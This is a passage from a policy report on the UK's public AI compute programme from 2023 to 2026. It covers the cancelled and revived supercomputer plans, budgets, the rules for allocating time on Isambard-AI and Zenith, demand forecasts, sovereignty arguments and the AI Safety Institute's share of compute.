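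## The expansion promised, cancelled and relaunched, 2023 to 2026

The government described Isambard-AI and Dawn as the first phase of the AIRR. Since November 2023 ministers have announced a larger second phase, cancelled it and then announced an even bigger one. By June 2026 these plans had produced one new machine, Zenith, the £36 million addition in Cambridge.

### Two promises in autumn 2023

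Jeremy Hunt promised a further £500 million for AI compute in the Autumn Statement of November 2023. DSIT said the money would expand the AIRR over two years and give start-ups and other small firms access to it, but named no machine, site or number of chips. According to the BBC's *£500m for AI 'innovation centres' announced by chancellor*, Hunt wanted more "innovation centres" to make Britain an "AI powerhouse", after "the success of the supercomputing centres in Edinburgh and Bristol". That praise was premature, because Isambard-AI in Bristol still had little more than a contract and a site, and Edinburgh's ARCHER2 has no GPUs.

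Edinburgh was also expecting a much larger computer, the £800 million exascale machine that the Ghahramani panel wanted by 2026. According to slides by the director of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology, a working group started on the business case in March 2019, long before the panel met. It had a first draft by August, but UKRI began its formal approvals only in March 2023.

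The government named Edinburgh as its preferred site in October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit. In UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, Michelle Donelan put AI safety first among the machine's uses. Scientists mainly wanted an exascale computer for simulation, so her emphasis reflects ministers' priorities that autumn more than the machine's design.

### The cancellation

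Labour won the July 2024 general election. On 25 July Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, told an MP that the Edinburgh project "remains subject to HMG business case approvals". About a week later DSIT dropped it, along with Hunt's £500 million for the AIRR. DSIT blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" left by the Conservatives, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*.

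The Herald reported that DSIT kept the original £300 million for the AIRR because it had already distributed that money. Isambard-AI and Dawn were therefore safe. But the AIRR no longer had a funded second phase, which may be why the larger version of Dawn planned for 2024 never appeared.

The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for a computer it expected to be 50 times faster than any in the country. One businessman called the decision "idiotic", and the trade body techUK urged ministers to make new proposals quickly.

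### Whether the money existed

Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, insisted that there had been nothing to cut. In a Commons debate on 2 September, recorded in Hansard's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), he said that the previous Prime Minister and Chancellor had announced schemes and allocated "not a single penny" to them. He repeated this in November to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, in *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), and added that nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the funds. Kyle said he could take the £1.3 billion from the rest of his budget, look for new money, or keep talking about projects that had no funding.

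Andrew Griffith, the former science minister who now shadowed Kyle, told the Commons that the exascale project was costed and funded. UKRI would have paid for it from a budget of nearly £9 billion a year. Griffith said that Donelan had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority, and that the buying of equipment had begun. He also told the BBC that officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year.

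The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Treasury sets departments' budgets in multi-year spending reviews, and the settlement in force in 2024 ended in March 2025. Much of the £1.3 billion would have been spent after that date, when DSIT had no agreed budget at all. Griffith acknowledged in the debate that the next review "had not fully happened", and he relied partly on increases in research spending promised in the Conservative manifesto. A single year's underspend could not have covered the gap.

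Later evidence also supports what Kyle said about the budget. In a written answer that September, Clark said that the March 2023 Budget allocated "no new funding" to the exascale project. Sir Ian Chapman, who became UKRI's chief executive in 2025, told MPs that UKRI had written a business case but that there "just was not enough fiscal headroom" to proceed. His evidence appears in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026).

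But Kyle went too far when he said that the programme "did not exist". Edinburgh had a building and UKRI had spent years preparing. As recently as March 2024 Griffith had told Parliament that the government had "committed funding of £900m" to the exascale machine and the AIRR, and a university could reasonably rely on that. UKRI could also have found the £1.3 billion, about 3% of its budget over five years, by cutting other research, but Kyle and the Treasury decided that the computers were not worth that.

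### The twentyfold target

The week before the cancellation, DSIT announced that Matt Clifford would write a plan for AI. Clifford is an investor who chairs ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and he helped organise the Bletchley summit. His AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared in January 2025 and set a target of expanding public AI computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

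Ministers have described this target in two ways. In a 2025 written answer, the UK Parliament's *University of Edinburgh*, DSIT said it would increase "the UK's AI compute capacity" twentyfold. In the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the UK government applied the target only to the AIRR. The narrower target is the one with a budget, and it is far smaller. DSIT expects private companies to own the vast majority of the country's AI hardware, much of it in "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government helps developers get land and electricity. It forecasts that Britain will need AI data centres with a total capacity of at least 6 gigawatts by 2030. Isambard-AI's site was designed around 5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of that.

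Keir Starmer promised £1 billion for the AIRR at London Tech Week in June 2025. Later that week the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Together the two commitments come to as much as £1.75 billion, more than the £1.3 billion that Labour had cancelled. But the AIRR's £1 billion, spread over the five years to 2030, averages £200 million a year, less than the £250 million a year that Hunt had offered for two years.

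In the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, ministers said the Edinburgh computer would be the most powerful in the country and "vastly exceed" ARCHER2, but they no longer called it an exascale machine. They left its size for officials to decide. They hoped it would lead to personalised medical treatments, cleaner air travel and better climate models. They did not list AI safety among its uses, though Donelan had listed it first 20 months earlier.

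### The Compute Roadmap

Under the Roadmap, DSIT would raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 in 2030. It planned to spend about £250 million on AI computing infrastructure in the first stage and about £750 million on further AIRR expansion from 2027, with annual spending reaching more than £300 million in 2029. Most of the money was therefore due late in the decade. Chips bought in 2029 should be faster than those on sale in 2025, but researchers have to wait for them.

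DSIT intended to buy supercomputers for training large models and rent cloud capacity for lighter or less predictable work. It said the competition to supply the cloud capacity would begin in 2025, but gave no separate sum for it. It also wanted private partners to help design, build and perhaps operate new machines.

Rented capacity fits awkwardly with the Roadmap's emphasis on sovereignty. DSIT defined sovereignty as the ability "to act independently and effectively where it matters most", and said it did not mean self-sufficiency. In practice, DSIT wanted computers in Britain directed towards national goals, "not just capacity rented from abroad". A cloud contract could meet that test if the data centre were in Britain, but Britain would lose the capacity when the contract ended.

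### Safety in the new plans

The word "safety" occurs three times in the Roadmap, twice in the paragraph on AISI and once in a list of fields that benefit from international collaboration. Growth and sovereignty, by contrast, are themes throughout the document. Kyle's foreword presents compute as a source of "scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness, and sovereign capability", and one of the four main parts is about building sovereign capability. DSIT's examples of scientific missions that would receive computing time were engineering biology, fusion and other frontier physics, materials, medicine and quantum technology.

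"Security" appears more often, but DSIT usually used it to mean protection against hackers, national security or reliable supplies, not the behaviour of AI models. In the UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers presenting the document spoke of strengthening "our defence and security" and mentioned AISI once, as an organisation that would have dedicated access.

AISI's position did improve in one respect. In the Roadmap, DSIT replaced its vague 2023 promise of priority with a dedicated share of the AIRR, which AISI itself would allocate. AISI would use this share to evaluate models, attack them to find their weaknesses, and analyse the risks of frontier AI. DSIT added that the institute had to work independently and needed reliable computers in "trusted environments". But DSIT did not say how large the share would be, and it gave the same guarantee to the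 Sovereign AI Unit.

Kyle was still interested in safety. He told the Lords committee in November 2024 that AISI had been "a real success", and promised legislation to make it more independent and require companies to submit new models for testing. But he treated safety as a matter of regulation and computing as infrastructure for growth. The Conservatives had linked the two at Bletchley, where safety was the main argument for buying computers. Under Labour, AISI became one guaranteed user of computers that the government was buying for other reasons.

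### The AI Hardware Plan

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, published DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) on 8 June 2026. Its largest item is a £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reports that the machine will start operating in 2030 and combine "proven and next-generation processors".

DSIT reserved £400 million of the £750 million for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment, which is a promise, made before a product is on the market, to buy it if it performs as specified. The commitment is for chips designed for inference, which means running a trained model. DSIT had earlier offered £100 million, and planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026. The remaining £250 million would go on other specialised hardware, leaving £350 million for the rest of the project.

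The UK government announced a "new" £1.1 billion plan, but about two-thirds of the money appears to come from existing funding. Three days later, Emran Mian, the most senior official at DSIT, told the Public Accounts Committee that the plan's new machine belonged to the AIRR programme of over £1 billion, which DSIT already had funding to deliver. The Roadmap had set aside about £750 million for AIRR expansion from 2027, which matches the price of the machine. If this is the same money, Zenith, the cloud contracts and any other additions have to share the programme's remaining £250 million or so.

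Mian said that in the past the department would have bought the fastest chips available, probably from one or two American companies. It now wanted to mix chips to give British chip designers their first large customer, and was "linking our research spend much more explicitly to our industrial strategy". In the plan, DSIT praised companies including Fractile, which is developing chips for inference, and Lumai, which computes with light.

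This could be good industrial policy but make the machine harder to use. Researchers on Dawn had to do extra work to use Intel's chips, even though those chips had years of software behind them. A start-up's first product is likely to run fewer programs than Intel's chips do. Inference chips could suit safety researchers who want to put millions of questions to an open-weight model. But if the designers have given up flexibility for speed, the chips may be of little help to researchers who train models from scratch or read a model's internal activity.

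The University of Bristol made the case for sovereignty more bluntly in *UK Sovereign AI*, its account of that week. A decision taken abroad had just cut British firms off from an American frontier model overnight, and the university concluded that for anyone who rents AI from another country, "someone else holds the off switch". A public supercomputer would only partly solve this problem, because the firms would also have needed another suitable model to run on it.

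In the plan, DSIT said the hardware programme "complements" its work on AI safety. The security measures are mostly about the chips themselves. They include £18 million for research on secure hardware such as CHERI, a British processor technology that prevents many of the memory errors hackers exploit.

### Two machines at £750 million

The government is now planning two supercomputers at £750 million each. The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2 as the general computer for British science and is not part of the AIRR. Its £750 million includes five years of running costs and an allowance for overruns, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026).

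| | Edinburgh machine | AIRR mixed-chip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Main work | Simulation, with some AI | AI |
| Known uses of the £750 million | Construction, five years of operation, contingency | £400 million for specialised chips |
| Expected in service | End of 2027 | 2030 |
| Position in June 2026 | Tender for the hardware about to open | First chip award due that summer |

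Edinburgh's timetable has slipped. In the Roadmap DSIT expected the machine in early 2027, but Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee in June 2026 that it would arrive at the end of 2027. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026. The Stack's *UK's new supercomputer is coming 13 months too late, NAO report* puts the delay at just over a year, which would mean a start in December 2027 or early 2028. Chapman said UKRI had paid for several smaller systems to cover the gap, and that together they would provide more capacity than ARCHER2. British researchers can also apply for time on European machines such as Germany's JUPITER, because Britain has joined the EU's supercomputing partnership.

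Officials have also become more cautious about how fast the Edinburgh machine will be. DSIT said in the Roadmap that it would rank among the top five supercomputers of 2025. Chapman would promise only the top 50, because UKRI had not yet chosen the hardware. A computer ranked 50th would be much slower than Isambard-AI, which ranked 13th in June 2026, but £750 million ought to buy one that ranks well above 50th.

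### How much of the increase is real

Measured by spending, the twentyfold expansion has barely begun, although it is almost fully funded. DSIT has over £1 billion for it in a spending period that runs to March 2030. The only completed purchase in these plans is Zenith, which accounts for less than 4% of the money. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, counted Zenith towards the target in an answer published on Parallel Parliament in February 2026. As of June 2026, DSIT had not yet awarded the first chip contract for the large machine.

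The mixed-chip machine's late date is a risk because any delay beyond March 2030 would push part of its cost into years for which the Treasury has set no budget, as happened with the exascale project. Starmer's government has also ended since it made these plans, so another Prime Minister is now responsible for keeping the promise.

The increase in capacity is harder to measure. DSIT's starting figure of 21 AI exaflops is the advertised 8-bit speed of Isambard-AI alone, but DSIT did not say at what precision it would count the 420. The table uses each manufacturer's highest figure, which for Zenith is the 4-bit speed of the 576 GPUs that Cambridge appears to have used in its TOP500 test.

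| | AI exaflops | Cost | Cost per AI exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 21.6 | £225 million | £10.4 million |
| Zenith | about 5.8 | £36 million | £6.2 million |
| Still needed by 2030 | about 393 | about £960 million | £2.4 million |

On this count the AIRR has about 27 AI exaflops, or 1.3 times its 2025 capacity. To reach 420 exaflops, each remaining pound must buy about two and a half times as much computing power as a pound spent on Zenith. The comparison is rough, because Isambard-AI's grant covered more than hardware and Zenith's chip count is an estimate. Still, an improvement of that size by 2029 is plausible for ordinary AI chips. The improvement from novel chips, on which DSIT plans to spend £400 million, is harder to predict.

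The number of chips in the AIRR will grow much less than twentyfold. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip and Zenith about £62,000, with everything included. At those prices, £960 million would buy between 15,000 and 23,000 more chips, giving the AIRR roughly four times as many as it had in 2025. The remaining factor of five has to come from faster chips and from the way DSIT counts their speed.

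Zenith's chips are about two and a half times as fast as Isambard-AI's at 16-bit precision, and the advertised AI figures differ by the same ratio, so for chips like these the advertised figure is a fair guide to progress. It could be badly misleading for inference chips that work only at low precision, because DSIT could count all their exaflops towards the target even though they couldn't be used to train a model at 16 bits.

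Even a genuine twentyfold increase would leave the AIRR further behind the leading machines. If those machines keep doubling in performance every nine months, they will be about a hundred times as fast in 2030 as in 2025. In the Roadmap, DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

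## Who gets time on the machines

Isambard-AI provides most of the AIRR's computing time. Its 5,448 GPUs would supply 47.7 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. Users pay nothing, so officials have to ration the time. Since 2025 they have done this through several access routes. The last column of the table shows how long the whole machine would take to deliver each award.

| Route | Who may apply | GPU hours per project | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
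|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3.7 hours |
| Innovator | Larger teams from universities, industry and elsewhere | 50,000 to 150,000 | 9 to 28 hours |
| AI for Science | UK researchers in any sector | 200,000 to 1 million | 1.5 to 7.6 days |
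| AI open access call | UK researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 9 hours to 10.7 days |
| Sovereign AI Unit | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million | 7.6 days |

An award of 1 million GPU hours is about 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. In practice, a project spreads its hours over time on a small part of the machine. A Gateway user who spread 10,000 GPU hours evenly over the three months allowed would keep four or five GPUs busy, which is roughly one of the machine's 1,362 nodes.

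That is enough for most safety research on existing models, such as running an open-weight model or studying its internal workings. It is half of what Tice and colleagues needed to train one small language model from scratch.

### The one-week call of June 2025

Before any of these routes existed, UKRI invited people with "a clear need for AI compute" to express interest in using the machines during testing. The government's Sovereign AI programme ran the first competition with published subjects and criteria. The government announced it on 30 June 2025, as Isambard-AI entered its next phase of tests, and closed it a week later.

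The call had four priority subjects:

- fundamental AI research, especially "embodied" AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot
- AI for the biosciences
- AI for discovering materials
- AI for defence and national security

AI safety was not on the list, although a safety team could have applied under fundamental research. Applicants had to belong to a research group in a university or a public sector research organisation, so companies could not apply.

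Applicants answered 17 questions online, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the answers, looking for ambitious projects within the four subjects or opportunities that would be impossible without Isambard-AI. Applicants also had to have done frontier AI research on GPUs before, and to show that a shortage of chips, not expertise, was holding them back. The experience requirement was sensible for a pilot, because experienced teams cope better with the faults of a machine still in testing. Together with the one-week deadline, it favoured groups that already had decent hardware.

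On 17 July, the day of the official launch, DSIT published guidance on two standing routes, Gateway and Rapid Access.

### The small awards

New users usually get access through Gateway. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives the rules as of October 2026. The lead researcher's contract with an eligible British organisation must last longer than the project. There is no closing date, and no limit on the number of applications as long as each one is self-contained.

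By that autumn, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) had taken over DSIT's role in the AIRR. Staff from BIST and UKRI give each application what UKRI calls a "light touch review". They ask whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and for whom, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its "missions" or other policy priorities. They then sort the applications into three tiers.

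Every two weeks the staff share out any free time. The top tier comes first, with priority for people who have never used the AIRR, and any remaining time goes to the middle tier. When there isn't enough time for all the good applications, the staff choose partly by lottery. This is reasonable for small awards, since assessors can rarely separate proposals of similar quality and a careful ranking could take more effort than the award is worth.

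Successful applicants should be able to start about a month after applying. Someone who has used more than 90% of an award can ask once for 50% more, which brings the maximum to 15,000 GPU hours.

Safety researchers are at a slight disadvantage on the question about policy priorities. UKRI is "particularly keen" on projects that serve the government's six missions, which include economic growth, the health service and clean energy, or eight industrial sectors, from life sciences to financial services. AI safety is on neither list, though UKRI suggests some related topics, such as algorithms that resist adversarial attacks or explain their decisions. A safety project is therefore eligible, but applicants have to connect it to the government's other priorities.

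On 15 October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Gateway route. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* also lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith as available, so new users can no longer apply for time on Dawn, the AIRR's first working computer.

Rapid Access is for registered British businesses, up to medium size, that are developing pre-market AI products. UKRI offers each business 20,000 GPU hours over three months, twice as many as a university researcher can get through Gateway.

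Companies must contribute some of their own money because free computing legally counts as a subsidy. A small firm doing industrial research may receive computing time worth up to 70% of its project's eligible costs. The limit is 50% for a large firm on the Gateway route, and the limits are lower for work closer to a finished product. A Gateway award is worth £12,600 at £1.26 per GPU hour, which is roughly Isambard-AI's full hourly cost per GPU if every chip were always busy. To receive that award, a small firm would need a project with at least £18,000 in eligible costs, of which it would pay at least £5,400.

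This requirement applies to non-academic organisations but not to universities, so a charity that tests AI models might have to fund part of its project when an academic doing the same work would not.

### The larger calls

Researchers who want more than 20,000 GPU hours have had to wait for occasional competitions. The Innovator route, which DSIT closed to applications on 16 January 2026, offered up to 150,000 hours over six months. UKRI required academic project leaders to be lecturers or the equivalent, so most doctoral students and junior researchers could not lead one. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered up to 1 million hours for "AI for Science", which covered materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven discovery. According to the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*, panellists from AI, other sciences and high-performance computing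 judged those applications.

The biggest awards came in the summer of 2026, when the UK government's *AI open access call* offered each project up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. The call had 8 million hours in total, about 17% of the machine's annual capacity. That was enough for five of the largest projects or 160 of the smallest.

The applicants judged one another's proposals under a system called distributed peer review, which UKRI had tried out on the Innovator route. Each received up to five proposals to score. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* allows three to four weeks for scoring, and anyone who missed the deadline had their own proposal rejected automatically.

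Reviewers who are also competitors have a reason to mark each other down. To prevent this, officials divided the applicants into pools with separate budgets and assigned the reviews so that no one's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal. Using applicants as reviewers also means officials don't have to find dozens of outside experts, but some reviewers may know little about the subject they are judging, depending on how officials draw up the pools. As with Gateway, proposals fall into three tiers based on their scores, a partial lottery can settle close cases, and UKRI and BIST make the final decision.

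The call's four criteria were fit with the priority subjects, ambition, a proven need for more computing power, and attention to ethics and responsible research. The last is a mild version of the responsible-use test that Whittlestone and colleagues asked for in 2023. The priority subjects were almost the same as those of AI for Science. A safety researcher could have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools, but would have competed with projects closer to the call's main purpose of speeding up science.

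In 2023 DSIT promised the government's safety researchers priority without saying whether they could interrupt other people's work. The 2026 rules let officials pause a project's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", but do not mention safety or AISI as a reason.

In July 2026 the UK government also tried renting capacity. Its *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credit with commercial cloud companies. Officials planned to choose about 20 projects, which puts the maximum cost at about £8 million. They would hold a ballot if too many firms applied. Applications were open for one week. The assessors scored national benefit, the chance of a research breakthrough, the difference public support would make, and the team's ability to deliver.

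By November, all these larger competitions had closed, and the government's AIRR page listed only Gateway and Rapid Access. An academic who wanted to repeat Tice and colleagues' main comparison, which took about 60,000 GPU hours, would have had to wait for another call or get time outside the public routes.

### Reserved time and the Sovereign AI Unit

Several organisations have their own share of the machines. *The Isambard supercomputers* (Williams, 2025) reports that the University of Bristol keeps 5% of Isambard-AI and that DSIT allocated most of the rest. That 5% is about 2.4 million GPU hours a year. According to the Isambard documentation, the university's permanent academic staff can apply for some of it at any time, but the awards are much smaller than Gateway's. The UK government has also guaranteed shares to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, but the sizes of those shares are unpublished.

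The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to spend and works like a venture capital fund that can also offer things only a government has. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, the unit offers the start-ups it selects up to 1 million GPU hours each, along with government contracts and help with visa costs. To qualify, a start-up must do substantial AI research in Britain. The unit judges applicants on their relevance to national capability, their growth plans, the quality and ambition of their research, and how much they need the computing time.

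"Trust & assurance" is the closest of the unit's six focus areas to AI safety. The others are computing efficiency, new kinds of model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and "dual-use systems", a term that usually means technology with both civilian and military uses.

The unit announced its first awards in April 2026. It invested in Callosum, which builds infrastructure software for AI, and gave computing time to six other companies. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes their work:

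- Prima Mente applies AI to biology, and is building models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases.
- Doubleword makes it cheaper to run AI models.
- Cosine makes an AI assistant for programmers.
- Cursive builds AI for real-time online content.
- Odyssey develops AI that learns to predict how the world changes.
- Twig designs microbes and tests them in automated laboratories.

None of the six is mainly a safety company. If each received the maximum, together they would use about 13% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. In June the University of Bristol reported that Doubleword was running models on the machine at 90% to 95% below the cost of other leading providers. It did not say whether that comparison includes the cost of the chips, which Doubleword gets for free.

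Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued companies' access at around £20 million a year. This must be the total for all companies, since 1 million GPU hours would cost only about £1.3 million at £1.26 an hour. At that price, £20 million would pay for 16 million hours a year, a third of the machine's capacity. Commercial cloud companies usually charge more, so £20 million at their prices would pay for fewer hours.

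In June 2026 Sovereign AI doubled the computing time available to start-ups. More than 200 had applied, requesting over 67 million GPU hours in total, or about a third of a million each on average. Most of this demand was probably genuine, even though the time was free, because applicants had to show a real need for it.

### Who uses the time, and with what results

Olson reported in December 2026 that Isambard-AI was running at more than 90% of capacity, with a small margin left to keep queues short. Academic research received about three quarters of the time, and companies, mostly small and medium-sized, received roughly a quarter. A quarter of the machine's annual capacity is about 12 million GPU hours.

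These rounded shares appear to leave no room for AISI. Olson may have counted its work as research or left it out, and rounding could hide a share of a few per cent.

The fullest account of the AIRR's early results is the baseline evaluation by London Economics, which BIST published in November 2026. The consultants examined the AIRR's set-up and first period of operation, and surveyed its users. Salmon reports that they found 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

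The number of projects is a poor measure of how much computing they did. If all 414 had been Gateway awards, they would have used at most 4.1 million GPU hours without top-ups, less than a tenth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. One project at University College London has used more than half a million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The project's researchers are building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and studying how far such models memorise their training text.

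The government's January 2026 figure of more than 350 projects for Dawn alone probably covered both Dawn and Isambard-AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan gave the same number for the AIRR as a whole in February, in an answer on Parallel Parliament. If Dawn had accounted for 350 of the 414 university projects in the evaluation, few would have been left for the much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol.

The two-fifths figure calls for some caution because it comes from the users' own answers, and people who receive free computing time have a reason to speak well of it. "Innovations" could also cover a new method or dataset as well as a product on sale. A survey of users leaves out the people whose applications failed, who could have said what they did instead.

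Olson reports another survey, from May 2026, in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work that they could not have done without free access. This figure is also self-reported, but it fits the Ghahramani panel's finding that academics could not afford large amounts of cloud computing. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told Olson that some socially valuable projects would be displaced if his team charged a fee.

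The consultants found that the AIRR had enough capacity, which seems to conflict with a machine that is more than 90% full. Timing probably explains this. The consultants studied a period when demand was only starting to strain capacity. Olson visited later, and by then applicants for some projects had asked for ten times as much time as was available.

### What the machines are worth

A companion report to the evaluation gives a central estimate that Britain's public investments in AI computing return £6 for every £1 spent. The estimate covers those investments in general, so it does not show that Isambard-AI or Dawn has already earned six times its cost.

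The figure is not unusually high. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) put the return on that machine, which runs almost entirely on CPUs, at £8.30 per £1, based on more than £4.2 billion of benefits over five years. The comparison does not support the idea that AI computing earns an exceptional return. It also does not show that ordinary supercomputers are the better investment, because ARCHER2 had nearly finished its working life when it was assessed, while most of the AI computers' benefits are still to come.

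Estimates like these depend heavily on how economists value research whose commercial use may be years away. They are especially poor at measuring the value of safety research, since much of its benefit would be preventing accidents. An official who chose projects by expected economic return would have little reason to choose safety research.

### How much computing Britain wants

BIST also published a study of future demand by the consultancy Technopolis. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates that British users currently need 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031.

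Those numbers are very hard to believe. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 33 to 40 billion GPU hours would keep between 3.8 and 4.6 million H100s running constantly. Britain would need between a quarter and a third of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to just over 15 million H100s. The forecast for 2031 implies about 126 million H100s. At 700 watts each, they would draw 88 gigawatts, compared with the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres that DSIT expected the country to need by 2030. Newer chips will do the same work with less electricity, but the savings won't be large enough to close that gap.

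The study's estimate that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand does not fit either. If that means 15% of the GPU hours, those facilities would be supplying at least 5 billion hours a year, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI could provide. Perhaps the 15% refers to users, not hours. Confusing millions with billions would not explain the discrepancy, because 33 to 40 million hours is less than Isambard-AI can supply by itself.

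The way the consultants collected their data may be part of the problem. They relied partly on a questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which DSIT commissioned to measure demand up to 2035. The industry body techUK circulated it in its *Call for input* to anyone who used or expected to use such computers. People who answer an open call are likely to be heavier users than average, so scaling up their answers to the whole country could greatly overestimate demand. Technopolis itself warned that users of national facilities were probably over-represented.

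Technopolis expects demand to rise about thirtyfold by 2031, whereas the UK government had previously forecast only a 5.7-fold increase by 2035. The two forecasts may define demand differently, but ministers should not base the size of a new machine on either without seeing how the analysts reached it.

The study is more useful on who wants computing power. Almost half of surveyed users had access to local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on the commercial cloud. National facilities made up just under a third of academics' use. Technopolis also looked at five years of research publications and found that references to AI and computing grew fastest in the arts and humanities, rising by more than 200%. That growth probably started from a low base, and a paper that mentions AI may have needed very little computing.

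### The case for sovereignty

In June 2026 the American government briefly barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had launched days earlier. The export order applied even to Anthropic's own staff abroad. According to the University of Bristol, the company switched both models off for every customer rather than block only some users.

This gave supporters of public computing a concrete example of what they had warned about. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* had argued in general terms that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". After the ban, Andy Hazell, who wrote the University of Bristol's account, could point to British firms that had lost a service. Hazell's employer, the centre that runs Isambard-AI, wants funding for a bigger machine in the field opposite,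 with ten times the electricity supply.

Cosine's coding model, Lumen Sovereign, is the clearest attempt to use British computing time to build a substitute for American models. BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the companies helping to shape it. A bank could run the model on its own servers, keep its data there, and carry on working if an American supplier withdrew. In June Cosine planned to launch it in late 2026, but by December Olson was reporting a launch early the following year.

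Hazell calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but a single AIRR award could not produce one from scratch. At the speed Tice and colleagues achieved, 1 million GPU hours gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, from 2023. To approach the 2026 frontier, Cosine would also need chips from outside the AIRR, or an existing open-weight model to start from. Starting from a foreign model would still protect Cosine's customers from a sudden shutdown, because nobody can recall weights that a company has already downloaded.

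Olson argues that a British bank should use a domestic model rather than download a Chinese open-weight one because the bank has some say in what a domestic model learns to do, and because the same public investment supports research such as work on cancer vaccines. The second reason is a good argument for a public supercomputer, but it has little to do with sovereignty.

A more basic objection is that Isambard-AI runs on American chips. Olson replies that sovereignty comes in degrees and that no country has all of it. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC depends on equipment from ASML in the Netherlands. Narayan similarly argued at London Tech Week that June that Britain needs enough leverage to make its own choices but does not have to own every layer of the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more sceptical, and warns that some forms of public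 computing do nothing to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains and cannot create sovereignty on their own.

A company that rents a model can lose access to it in an evening, whereas a halt in chip sales would affect existing machines much more slowly. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Britain, the ones in Bristol would keep working, and the university could look for other suppliers while its spare parts lasted. But Britain could not easily buy replacement chips, and the government's plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 depends largely on buying more.

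## What safety research the machines have supported

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the first pilot projects, and several published safety studies used it too. To that extent, the government kept its 2023 promise to give its own safety researchers priority. But neither AISI nor the responsible ministry has published how many GPU hours the institute uses, and the available evidence suggests that safety research accounts for a small part of the machine's use.

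### AISI on Isambard-AI

The Bristol team had to plan for AISI from the start. Their paper on Isambard's login and security systems, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), says the machine "must support the UK's AI Safety Institute mission" as well as academic research, and so had to meet government cybersecurity standards. Isambard handles only information that the government classifies as Official, the lowest of three tiers. Most government work falls in that tier, so the limit probably affects little of AISI's research. But if the institute classified some of its findings on bioweapons as Secret, it would have to keep them on another system.

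By April 2024 the team planned to give AISI its own access to computing time, separate from the general allocation schemes and the university's share. The funding cancelled that August was for future machines, so Isambard-AI was not affected. AISI changed its name in 2025, and in July of that year the government promised it a dedicated share of the AIRR instead of priority access.

A dedicated share is better for most purposes, because AISI can plan around it and choose its own projects. But it also limits AISI, since it doesn't entitle AISI to priority over other users when it needs more time. The Sovereign AI Unit has the same guarantee for its start-ups.

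PoliticsHome (2024) reported that AISI would also help approve projects and be able to examine the code people ran on the machine, although the details were not settled. This would have partly met Whittlestone and colleagues' request for outside review of large users. The plan seems to have lapsed. Under the 2026 rules, officials or fellow applicants judge the proposals.

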